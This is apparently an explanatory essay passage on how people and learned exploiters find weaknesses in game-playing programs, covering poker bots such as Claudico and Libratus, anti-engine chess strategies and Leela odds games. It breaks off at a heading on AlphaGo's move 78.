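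In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, the learned exploiter found 86% of the exact figure for a player who acts at random. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, it found 94%. In a version of hold'em, against a player who always calls, the learned exploiter found 69% of the available winnings. Local best response found 99%, because it assumes that the opponent will call to the end, which was exactly right for this player. Against a player who acts at random, local best response found 65% and the learned exploiter 99%.

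Their chess experiment shows how a learned exploiter can miss a weakness completely. The exploiter learned to beat a chess program early in that program's training but failed against later versions. The researchers suspect that it never won a game against them by chance and so had nothing to learn from. But even the later versions weren't very strong. Even with search, the program couldn't beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, above level 5, so stronger settings of Stockfish would probably have beaten it.

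The same method did learn to beat a strong Go program, though it took longer the more that program searched. The opponent it trained won by reaching final positions that computer scoring counted as wins, but people would have removed the dead stones and given the game to the Go program.

Exploitability also distinguishes poorly between strong and weak programs in games like chess and Go. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, an opponent who knows one winning line can beat it every time. A superb chess program that loses to one such line is therefore as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move.

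Approximating an equilibrium protects a program more when a single mistake can lose only a little. In poker, playing an action slightly too often usually costs a small fraction of a big blind, so a program with small errors loses slowly. In Go, misjudging one large group of stones can lose the whole game, so a program can choose good moves almost everywhere and still lose nearly every game to an exploiter, as KataGo did.

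### The trade-off between safety and winnings

Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is unexploitable, but on average it wins nothing from a player who always chooses rock. Always playing paper beats that player every time until they switch to scissors. A compromise is to choose paper with probability *w* and play uniformly the rest of the time. On average, this wins *w* per game against a player who always chooses rock and loses *w* per game against one who always chooses scissors, so raising *w* increases the potential loss as much as the potential gain.

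In poker, an equilibrium strategy does win something from bad players. *Approximate exploitability* tested a near-equilibrium strategy for Leduc hold'em, with an exploitability of about 0.00001, against a badly trained agent. It won only 30% of what a best response would have. In Liar's Dice the figure was 87%, so the winnings given up by playing safe vary a lot from game to game.

An equilibrium player gains nothing from some of its opponent's mistakes. In Kuhn poker, the nit folds the queen whenever the opponent bets. An equilibrium player bluffs with the jack just often enough that calling and folding with the queen are equally profitable, so the nit loses nothing by folding too often. A best response would bluff with the jack every time the nit hadn't already bet, and would win 0.25 chips per hand.

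Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem to collect these extra winnings. It extends AlphaHoldem, an earlier poker program, with a network that reads the previous hands against the same opponent. It trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider collection of older versions, and deliberately flawed players the researchers wrote. They tested it against these flawed players and against new ones. The table gives average winnings in chips per hand, and the last column averages the best-response figures over each group of opponents.

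| Opponents | Equilibrium | AlphaExploitem without past hands | AlphaExploitem with past hands | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, met in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, met in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With access to past hands, the program won more than twice as much as the equilibrium strategy in every group. Without them, it did about as well as the equilibrium strategy in three of the four groups, so most of the gain came from adapting to the opponent.

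The evidence that AlphaExploitem gave up little safety to do this is weaker. Murgoci and colleagues tested it against an equilibrium strategy, and it nearly broke even. But the nit also breaks even against an equilibrium strategy, and it loses 0.25 chips per hand to a best response. Measuring AlphaExploitem's safety would require training an exploiter against it, which the researchers didn't do. Also, almost all the test opponents played fixed strategies. A human might play badly on purpose for fifty hands and then exploit the program's adjustment.

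In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) give an example of players losing by trying to exploit an opponent. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 411 people each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 simple programs, and had four language models play the same programs. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the game wasn't zero-sum, but uniform random play was still the equilibrium and won a third of rounds against any opponent.

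Some of the programs followed a fixed pattern, such as usually playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. People won well over a third of rounds against the simpler of these, and the strongest language models won even more. Other programs adapted to the player, predicting the next move from patterns in earlier ones and playing the move that beats it. Against the two hardest of these, people and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model from OpenAI, won less than a third of rounds, so they would have done better by choosing at random. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, larger models released in 2025, stayed slightly above a third.

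The participants were ordinary people, so experts might have done better. The researchers had also told them that the programs' strategies were fixed, which may have made them less wary of an opponent that adapted. Still, the result shows that looking for an opponent's weakness is risky when the opponent is doing the same.

The adaptive programs were very exploitable. They always played the counter to the move they predicted, so anyone who worked out the prediction rule could have won nearly every round. Nobody came close to that against the two hardest programs, even over 300 rounds. A program without an equilibrium guarantee can therefore stay ahead of human opponents for some time if its weakness is hard enough to find.

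## Why could professionals not find a lasting weakness in poker programs?

Professionals did find lasting weaknesses in an early no-limit program. In April and May 2015, four specialists in heads-up (two-player) no-limit hold'em played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers used each deal twice, giving one professional the cards that Claudico held against another. The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands.

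In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015), who helped build Claudico, calls this a relatively decisive win, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called it a statistical tie. The score leaves some doubt about who was stronger, but the hand records and the players' accounts show how the professionals won chips.

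### How the professionals beat Claudico

Claudico followed a strategy that its developers had computed in advance for a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the two nearest sizes, chosen at random. If *x* is the actual bet and *A* and *B* are the nearest smaller and larger sizes, all as fractions of the pot, the probability of treating the bet as *A* was

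*f*(*x*) = (*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*))

For example, a bet of 100 into a pot of 500 is 0.2 of the pot. If the nearest sizes in its strategy were 0 (a check) and 0.25, Claudico treated the bet as a check one time in six.

After rounding a bet, Claudico used the wrong pot size until the last betting round, when it recomputed its strategy with the correct one. In one hand it had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, but it looked up a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. It then folded an ace and a four, which had about a 33% chance of winning, although calling required only about 25%. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, went through the records with Ganzfried and agreed that the fold would have been reasonable for the smaller pot.

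The professionals caused these errors on purpose. Jason Les, another member of the team, told Pempus (2015, *Jason Les*) that they used strange bet sizes widely once they knew which ones the program handled badly. A human opponent would have adjusted, but Claudico was meant to play an equilibrium strategy and did not react, so they could repeat whatever worked. Polk thought the rounding was its biggest weakness.

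The professionals also exploited Claudico's bluffs. It sometimes bet all its chips into a small pot on the last betting round, which makes sense only if it holds a very strong hand in some cases and nothing in others. If the shared cards include three spades, a professional who holds the ace of spades knows that Claudico can't have the best flush, so the bet is more likely to be a bluff. Les sometimes called with weaker hands than usual for this reason. Claudico didn't properly account for which cards were missing from the deck when choosing its own bluffs.

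The developers noticed this problem too, and removed the largest bets partway through the match. Dong Kim, a third member of the team, later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' analysis, those bets had made money for Claudico. Players and developers could both misjudge what counted as a weakness. Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* reports that the professionals thought Claudico entered too many pots with bad hands by calling instead of raising. But Ganzfried's conversations with them suggested that it had profited overall from the hands it played that way.

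### How Libratus computed its strategy

Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown built Libratus from scratch for a rematch in 2017. Like Claudico, it started with a simplified game. A hand of hold'em has up to four betting rounds, the first when the players have only their two private cards and the others after three, four and five shared cards are on the table. The simplified game allowed a limited set of bet sizes. It kept all hands distinct in the first two rounds but grouped the 55 million possible hands in the third round into 2.5 million types, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million.

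Brown and Sandholm solved this game with a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind Cepheus, that samples hands instead of passing through the whole game each time. In each iteration, the program plays one simulated hand against itself. One side, the explorer, tries every action at each of its decisions and follows each one to the end of the hand. The other side picks one action at random, using its current probabilities. At each of the explorer's decisions, the program averages the actions' results, weighted by the explorer's current probabilities. It then adds the difference between each action's result and this average to that action's regret.

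Suppose the explorer calls half the time and raises half the time. In this hand, folding would lose 1 big blind, calling would win 1 and raising would win 3. The explorer's strategy therefore wins 2 on average, so the regret for raising goes up by 1, the regret for calling goes down by 1 and the regret for folding goes down by 3. The explorer will raise more often the next time it reaches this decision. The two sides swap roles for the next hand. Over many hands, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium of the simplified game. Libratus also usually skipped actions whose regret was very negative, which made the calculation about three times as fast.

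Libratus usually followed a strategy computed in advance, called the blueprint, in the first two betting rounds, where the blueprint was detailed. From the third round on, or earlier if little of the hand remained, Libratus computed a new strategy during play and treated each combination of cards separately.

The simplest way to compute a strategy for only part of a poker hand assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint up to that point, and an opponent who has played differently can exploit this. Libratus mostly used a safer method. If the blueprint estimates that a pair of kings is worth 5 big blinds to the opponent at this point, the calculation lets an imagined opponent with kings either take 5 big blinds and stop or play on against the new strategy. If the new strategy would let kings earn 7, the imagined opponent plays on, and the calculation changes the strategy to reduce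 that figure. It does this for every hand the opponent might have. Brown and Sandholm proved that if these estimates are off by at most Δ, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than that of the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the recomputed parts.

Libratus also used this method against unusual bets. If a professional bet an amount that wasn't in the simplified game, Libratus added that amount and computed a new response to it. It repeated this for every later unusual bet in the hand, which Brown and Sandholm call nested subgame solving. The calculation gave the opponent the option of taking the most they could have got from a familiar bet instead, so choosing an odd size should have gained them nothing. Libratus also changed its own bet sizes at random by up to 8% between hands, so the professionals kept facing new ones.

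Libratus still had a weakness in the first two rounds, where it rounded unfamiliar bets. Each night, its last component, the self-improver, picked three of the first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used most that day, giving priority to common ones that were far from any size in the blueprint. A supercomputer then computed equilibrium responses to them, and Libratus added those that were ready by morning.

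Libratus's self-improver used the professionals' bets only to decide which part of the game to work on. When computing a response to a new bet size, it usually also included a default size, so that the result wouldn't assume the opponent always chose the new one. Sandholm and Brown (2017) explained in *Science AMA Series* that Libratus also kept no statistics on its opponents and never used their cards, even those shown at the end of a hand. This avoided the risks of adapting to a particular player, and a better response to a bet size works against anyone who uses it.

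### The 2017 match

Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017 against Les, Kim, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, all specialists in the heads-up game. The match again used each deal twice. According to Spice's *Upping the Ante*, one player in each pair sat in the casino and the other in a separate room, and each played two hands at a time. A $200,000 prize pool gave each professional $20,000 and divided the rest according to how much better each did than the worst performer.

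That scheme rewarded each of them for beating the others, but they still worked together. They received records of the hands played, studied them each night and shared what they found.

Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and finished ahead of each of the four professionals. Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0002. That figure treats the hands as independent, which they were not, because both sides changed their play during the match. They acknowledge this and offer the figure mainly as a guide to how much luck there is in the game. The margin is large enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact probability.

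The professionals seemed close to catching up after six days. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that Libratus led for the first three days, but that the gap was under $50,000 after day six. That night the professionals decided to re-raise every hand. Les said they had reason to think Libratus would respond badly to one particular size of re-raise, and they used it all the next day. They lost heavily, which Les and Kim blamed partly on bad luck. Libratus's self-improver could only act overnight, so it can't explain that day's losses unless the professionals had already been using that size often.

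The players' accounts differ on how long the other weaknesses lasted. Chou told Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, that whenever they found one, it was gone the next day. In *The poker-playing AI is getting smarter and the humans are getting tired*, Les said that the team attacked specific weaknesses relentlessly in the early days, and that these slowly started to disappear after a few days. Both accounts fit a program that repaired about three weaknesses a night, because it would have a new response to a popular bet size by morning but might take several days to get to a less common one.

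But the professionals also had little way of knowing which weaknesses were real. Online, they normally use software that displays statistics on their opponent, and they didn't have it here. McAulay said they were never sure whether Libratus was folding less than before. A single day's results were also too noisy to tell them. The reported significance implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands over the whole match, and about 18 for an average day of 6,000 hands, which is more than Libratus's winning margin. Some of the weaknesses that vanished overnight may therefore have been runs of good luck.

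Libratus won at a higher rate later in the match, but this doesn't clearly show that the program improved. After a little over 80,000 hands, it led by about $750,000, or roughly 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Over the remaining hands, it won about 25 big blinds per 100. The repairs could have caused the increase, but so could the players' fatigue after more than two weeks of ten-hour days. Kim admitted to playing badly out of frustration, and near the end the players planned to rush through the remaining hands. Luck could also explain the difference between the two stretches, which is a little under two standard errors.

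### Which part of Libratus did the work?

Before the match, Brown and Sandholm tested parts of Libratus against their earlier program Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer poker competition. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −0.8 ± 1.5 |
| Blueprint, with rarely used actions removed in the last two rounds | 1.8 ± 2.1 |
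| Search during play, using only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knew | 5.9 ± 2.8 |
| Search during play, as in the match | 6.3 ± 2.8 |

Libratus's blueprint alone was about as strong as the older program, Baby Tartanian8, and search during play accounts for most of Libratus's winning margin. Almost none of the margin came from using bets unfamiliar to Baby Tartanian8, since Libratus did about as well without them.

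The exploitability tests are more relevant to finding weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm ran them on smaller forms of poker, where they could calculate the exact worst-case loss. In one test, the opponent could use a bet size missing from the program's simplified game. A program that rounded the bet lost 1.465 big blinds per hand to a perfect exploiter. Recomputing the strategy cut the loss to 0.148 with the simple method and 0.119 with the safer one, so most of the improvement came from responding to the actual bet.

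The safer method mattered more in another test, where the program recomputed its strategy once, at the start of the last betting round. The safer method cut exploitability by at least a factor of four in all three forms of poker. The simple method cut it even more in one form, but in another made the program almost ten times as exploitable as it was without search.

These tests are good evidence that search fixed the weakness the professionals had exploited in Claudico, which recomputed its strategy only in the last round. None of them measures the separate effect of the self-improver. That would have required Libratus to play the same professionals with the overnight repairs switched off, and nobody ran that match. Chou and Les both thought the changes made a difference, but they were relying on their memory of how the program had played a few days earlier.

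Search may have made the self-improver more important. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the professionals became more aggressive early in the hand as the match went on. Sandholm thought they wanted to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest. This would have shifted the contest to the rounds where Libratus still rounded bets and the self-improver was adding new responses. Those additions also widened the range of bets for which Libratus had computed responses, so even clear evidence that the self-improver helped would support the coverage explanation as well as the one about updating.

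Comparing the two matches doesn't separate the causes either. Les and Kim played in both, beating Claudico and losing to Libratus. But Libratus used about 15 million processor-core hours of computation before the match, compared with 2 to 3 million for Claudico, and it also had a better blueprint and used search in more of the hand.

### DeepStack and Pluribus

Two other programs beat professionals without overnight repairs. DeepStack, built at the University of Alberta at about the same time as Libratus, recomputed its strategy at every decision, beginning with the first one in each hand. In the first two rounds it looked only partway ahead and used a neural network to estimate what each possible hand was worth from there. It never had to round an opponent's bet, so it didn't need a self-improver to fill in missing bet sizes.

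New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players* reports that DeepStack beat 11 professionals. They played 3,000 hands each, compared with 30,000 each against Libratus, so they had much less time to find a weakness. Brown and Sandholm also point out that the professionals weren't heads-up specialists and that DeepStack's developers never showed it beating earlier leading programs. Brown and Sandholm had a rival claim to defend, but both criticisms of the test are fair. DeepStack did pass a different test by beating local best response, which had beaten the leading programs of 2016.

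Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-player program from 2019, combined a blueprint with search that looked only a few moves ahead. Where the search stopped, the program modeled each player as able to choose among four ways of continuing, such as folding or raising more often, so it did not rely on opponents following one predictable strategy.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days with five professionals at the table and won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands after a correction for luck. Brown and Sandholm took its fairly steady results as a sign that the players hadn't found a weakness. An equilibrium offers no protection against several opponents at once, so Pluribus is evidence that a program can hold off professionals for some time without a formal guarantee. But 10,000 hands is a short trial, and the professionals weren't allowed to cooperate against the program.

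### Professionals and solvers since Libratus

Professionals now study with solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies for particular situations. Les said before the 2017 match that these tools had already made the game much tougher since Claudico. But people still can't copy the programs' play exactly. Kim estimated that Libratus mixed 10 or 15 bet sizes where a human usually has one or two, and said that doing this correctly would be far too complicated for a person (Reddit interview, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Bot makes poker pros fold*).

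Little has been published on how professionals fare when they try to beat a current solver over a long period. Online poker sites look for programs and confiscate their winnings, so extended contests in ordinary games are unlikely to become public. Brown and Sandholm withheld Libratus's code because people play heads-up poker for money. Outsiders therefore could never train an exploiter against their own copy of Libratus, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, and the search for its weaknesses effectively ended after 20 days.

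## Why did human strategies against chess engines stop working?

Chess players once had counter-strategies that worked against one engine after another. David Levy, a Scottish master who played quiet waiting moves against computers, beat the reigning computer world champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0 in 1984. Five years later he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, a forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue. Grandmasters using similar methods still won games until the mid-2000s. These methods worked because of how engines searched.

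### Alpha-beta search and its horizon

Traditional chess engines look ahead with alpha-beta search, which gives the same answer as checking every line to the same depth but skips moves that can't affect it. Suppose an engine has found that one move leaves it a pawn ahead against the best reply. It then tries another move and finds a reply that wins one of its knights. That move is already worse, so the engine drops it without checking the opponent's other replies. The method needs both players to see the whole board, so it doesn't work for variants with hidden pieces, such as Fog of War chess.

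Alpha-beta saves the most work when the engine tries the best moves first. With about 35 legal moves per turn, looking eight half-moves ahead (four by each player) produces about 2.25 trillion positions, but with perfect ordering alpha-beta has to score only about 3 million of them. Each extra half-move still multiplies the work by about six, so the engine can search only to a limited depth.

The engine uses an evaluation function to score each position where its search stops. For decades, programmers wrote this function by hand. It counted material (roughly nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn) and adjusted for features such as king safety. Engines also follow captures a little further so that the search doesn't end halfway through an exchange. A danger beyond the last position searched doesn't affect the score, a problem programmers call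 the horizon effect.

Slow plans exploited the engine's search horizon. If an attack needs ten preparatory moves, the damage appears about 20 half-moves later. An engine that looks 12 half-moves ahead gives similar scores to moves that stop the attack and moves that ignore it. By the time the danger affects the score, it may be too late to defend.

Closed positions, where locked pawns block the lines that rooks, bishops and queens need, gave people time for such plans. These positions contain few captures and threats, so engines gained little from calculating more accurately than their opponents. In open positions, one human miscalculation could lose a piece.

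A fortress is a position where the side with less material can't be broken down. Searching further doesn't help the engine much here, because it still has its extra material at the end of every line and its evaluation stays high. The game is a draw if each side makes 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, but that draw is 100 half-moves away when the count begins.

Mackenzie, a chess blogger, describes accidentally reaching a position with completely blocked pawns against a weakened version of the engine Fritz 7. He had twice lost a rook for a minor piece, but the game ended in a draw on move 192. He later gave a position from the game to the stronger Fritz 9, which after 15 minutes still evaluated White as 2.6 pawns ahead, although White had no way to open a line for the rooks.

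### From Kasparov to Nakamura

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost his first game against Deep Blue in February 1996 but won the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the May 1997 rematch 3½–2½. IBM's team modified the program between games, partly to fix weaknesses the match had revealed. The team could also study hundreds of Kasparov's games, while he had no access to Deep Blue's recent ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Deep Blue would have done against a champion who had been able to study it.

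Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor, had that opportunity in Bahrain in 2002. The developers of Deep Fritz froze the program before the match and gave him a copy to practise against for several months. He won games two and three by playing conservatively for long-term advantages, but lost game five to a blunder. In game six he instead sacrificed a piece to attack, and according to ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise* (2002), Fritz found a brilliant defence. The match ended 4–4. Kasparov also drew two matches in 2003, 3–3 against Deep Junior and 2–2 against X3D Fritz.

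Engines then pulled ahead. In November 2005, three former world champions lost 8–4 to a team of engines in Bilbao. Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz on 21 November is the last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions.

Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in late 2006. As before, he had a copy to practise against, this time for about six weeks, and the developers could make only limited changes to its opening moves during the match. He steered the first five games into quiet positions, but The Washington Times (2006) reported that Fritz was now very strong in these too. In game two, he overlooked that Fritz could checkmate him in one move. In game four, he held a draw with a fortress that the engine couldn't break through, according to ChessBase's *Kramnik vs Deep Fritz* (2006). Needing a win in the last game, he chose a sharper opening and lost. Fritz won the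 match 4–2, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006).

The same player, using much the same approach against a frozen program, won two games in 2002 and none in 2006. Some commentators thought he missed a win in game one, so the real gap may have been smaller than the score. But the pattern fits how search works. Looking further ahead exposed the slow plans, while the fortress still worked.

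Locked positions could even win games if time was short enough. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a game with three minutes per player and no added time. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how Nakamura closed the position, twice offered a rook for a minor piece, and relied on Rybka to overpress in order to avoid a fifty-move draw. An engine scores a draw as zero, so as the fifty-move limit approaches, it rates any capture or pawn move that keeps its score positive above a draw, even if the move opens its own position to attack. According to michechess89's *Nakamura CRUSHES Rybka in 271 Moves (+ Video)*, the game lasted 271 moves, which left Nakamura about two-thirds of a second per move.

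Rybka had the same trouble at slower speeds that year, in a handicap match against the grandmaster Vadim Milov. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* reports that Rybka, starting a pawn down, lost after making delaying moves in a closed position while Milov built up an attack. In the two games without a material handicap, Milov drew one and lost the other.

By 2014 Nakamura couldn't beat Stockfish even with another engine's help. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* describes a match in which he could consult an older version of Rybka, rated about 200 points below Stockfish. Stockfish won both parts 1½–½. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* suggested that misjudging locked positions was perhaps Stockfish's only weakness, but Nakamura didn't win a game.

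### Deeper search and learned evaluation

Faster computers explain only part of the engines' improvement. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second on special hardware. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 examined fewer than 20,000 per second on a mobile phone and won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Its opponents were far weaker than Kasparov, but its performance rating of 2898 was well above any human's rating at the time.

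Human strategies stopped working partly because engines got better at pruning. Alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that cannot change the result of the search. Later engines also search moves that look unpromising to a lower depth, at the risk of missing a good one, and search them further only if something interesting turns up. If each additional half-move then multiplies the work by two instead of six, a computer that is 1,000 times faster can search ten half-moves further instead of four. This extra depth mostly stopped slow plans from working.

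Improving the evaluation took longer. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions through self-play, convincingly beat Stockfish 8, whose evaluation was still mostly handcrafted. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions per second, so it didn't win by calculating more. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) tests later versions of Stockfish on two decisive positions from these games that Stockfish 8 misjudged. Stockfish 12, released in 2020 and the first version with a neural network, evaluated them much better.

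Stockfish kept alpha-beta search when it adopted the network. A network normally slows the search, but most chess moves change only one or two pieces, so Stockfish's network updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish 12 could still search about 4.6 million positions per second on the book's test computer. It looked far ahead and made better judgements where it stopped, which reduced both weaknesses.

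### What engines still get wrong

Learned evaluation didn't remove the errors. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, was losing to Stockfish but drew by building a fortress. Stockfish scored one position from the game at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. At five million positions per second, that search would take about 37 minutes, far longer than an engine gets for a move in most games. Stockfish's score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, which normally means a winning chance of more than 99%.

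Engines have the same problem in constructed positions. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested engines on variations of a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose. In one variation, White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, a bishop and many pawns, but the position is a draw because Black's strongest pieces are trapped behind their own pawns. Stockfish didn't recognise the draw. It did better on variations with fewer lines to calculate, which suggests it was solving them by search.

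Some errors appear in less artificial positions too. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared scores that should agree, such as those for a position and its mirror image, or for a position before and after a forced move. It found inconsistencies in both Leela and Stockfish, including the version of Stockfish with a neural network. But to match Leela's strength, the tests limited Stockfish to about 81,000 positions per evaluation, which it can search in a small fraction of a second. The results also don't show that a person could win a game by exploiting these inconsistencies.

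Engines can therefore still be exploited, but their known weaknesses are hard for people to use. A fortress lets a losing player draw, so an engine that misjudges one usually draws instead of winning. To win, the human also needs the engine to overreach, as Rybka did. The human must first reach a locked position without losing on the way, against an opponent that takes advantage of any tactical mistake. By contrast, the weakness that an amateur used against Go programs made them lose games they were winning.

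The engines' long winning record also partly reflects how few people have seriously tried to beat them. Nobody has won under tournament conditions since 2005, but major matches on equal terms ended in 2006, so grandmasters have had little reason to spend months looking for a way to beat Stockfish.

### Odds games from 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, handicap games have given strong players a reason to try again. Leela bots on the website Lichess play without a knight, a rook, a queen or some other combination of pieces. Anyone can practise against them, and by December 2025 they had played over a million games. The table shows the main published results.

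| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s per move | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s per move | 3½–4½ |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
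| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s per move | 9½–4½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players, average rating 2166 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s per move | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | Blitz | 14–20 |

Most of these scores come from people who run the bots, although the games are public. A human win in an odds game also doesn't mean that the engine has a flaw, because the human starts with a winning position and only has to keep it.

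The first bot used an ordinary Leela network with a contempt setting, which makes an engine avoid draws and play as if its opponent were weaker. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the developers then trained a specialised network on knight-odds games between that bot and an engine that imitated strong human play. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that, in games with three minutes plus two seconds per move, Navara won four, drew one and lost one against the old network, while Liang drew four and lost six against the new one. Two short matches can't measure the improvement precisely, but a difference that large is unlikely to be luck. The improvement supports both the updating and coverage explanations, since the update consisted of training against a human style of play.

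More search did not always help Leela when it started a game without a knight or queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots, says in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that with too much search the engine rates every move as hopeless and picks whichever would last longest against a perfect opponent. Such moves set fewer traps for a person, so he limited Leela to 20,000 positions per move without a knight and 800 without a queen.

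Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, showed that the old methods still had some value when the human had time and an extra knight. He won the first two games with closed, symmetrical pawn structures, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. After the first day, Kaufman raised Leela's limit to 30,000 positions, and Leela outscored Benjamin by a point over the remaining five games. By then Benjamin was also protecting his lead, and he took draws in two games where he was ahead in material.

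Humans do much better in these games when they have more time. At three minutes plus two seconds per move, the rook-odds bot won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. At the November 2025 event, Leela still played at blitz speed, but far weaker players had 90 minutes and won five of 31 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the two results and estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 Elo points to the humans. Even so, nobody won with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Lichess.

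Some players improved with experience. The queen-for-knight challenge offered $300 to the first player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Several grandmasters and nine international masters failed. Xiong, rated over 2700 in blitz, had a losing record on his first day but won overall. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that he credited earlier practice against the queen-odds bot. Both of Nakamura's wins in his rook-odds match came near the end (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). But these are a few very strong players, and Xiong stood out because he succeeded. Practice had not made most of the others competitive, and the developers kept improving the bots over the same two years.

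The clearest example of a repeatable counter-strategy came from a much weaker player. In July 2025 an amateur rated 2082 on Lichess posted three blitz draws against the rook-odds bot on the discussion page about Nakamura's match. In each game he built a wall of pawns and then moved a piece back and forth until he had a draw, using a knight in the first game and mostly his king in the other two. The longest game lasted 125 moves. He chose which games to post, and the bot often accepts repetition when it is far behind, so we can infer little from the draws about his chances of winning. Still, he began each game a rook ahead, and locking the position only got him a draw.

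## What did Lee Sedol's win in game four show, and why did human wins at Go then end?

Professionals were still beating the best Go programs almost two decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Alpha-beta search had never worked well at Go because a player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function. Players take turns placing identical stones on a 19×19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones, so there is no equivalent of being a queen ahead in chess.

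In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Game four is the only formal game that AlphaGo lost to a human.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Its policy network first trained on 30 million positions from games on an online server, and learned to predict the human expert's move correctly 57% of the time. A copy of the network then improved by playing randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, until it won more than 80% of games against the original.

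The improved copy played itself to produce training data for the value network, which learned to predict the winner. Each of the 30 million training positions came from a different game, because a network trained on whole games had memorised their results instead of learning to judge positions.

During play, AlphaGo combined the networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation starts by following moves that the search has already examined. At every position along the way, it picks the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the move's average result in earlier simulations. The other is a bonus that encourages exploration:

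bonus ∝ *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *P* is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and *N* is the number of simulations that have already tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network gives one estimate of it, and a fast, simple policy plays the game out to the end to give another. AlphaGo averages the two and uses the result to update every move on the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move it tried most often.

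The bonus means that AlphaGo spends little time on moves to which the policy network gives a low probability. If the network gives one move a probability of 40% and another 0.01%, and their average results are equal, the search tries the first move about 4,000 times before it tries the second once.

AlphaGo took these probabilities from the network trained on human moves. Silver and colleagues found that this network worked better in the search than the stronger copy trained further by self-play, presumably because people choose from a wider range of promising moves. The search therefore concentrated on moves that strong human players were likely to make.

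### Move 78

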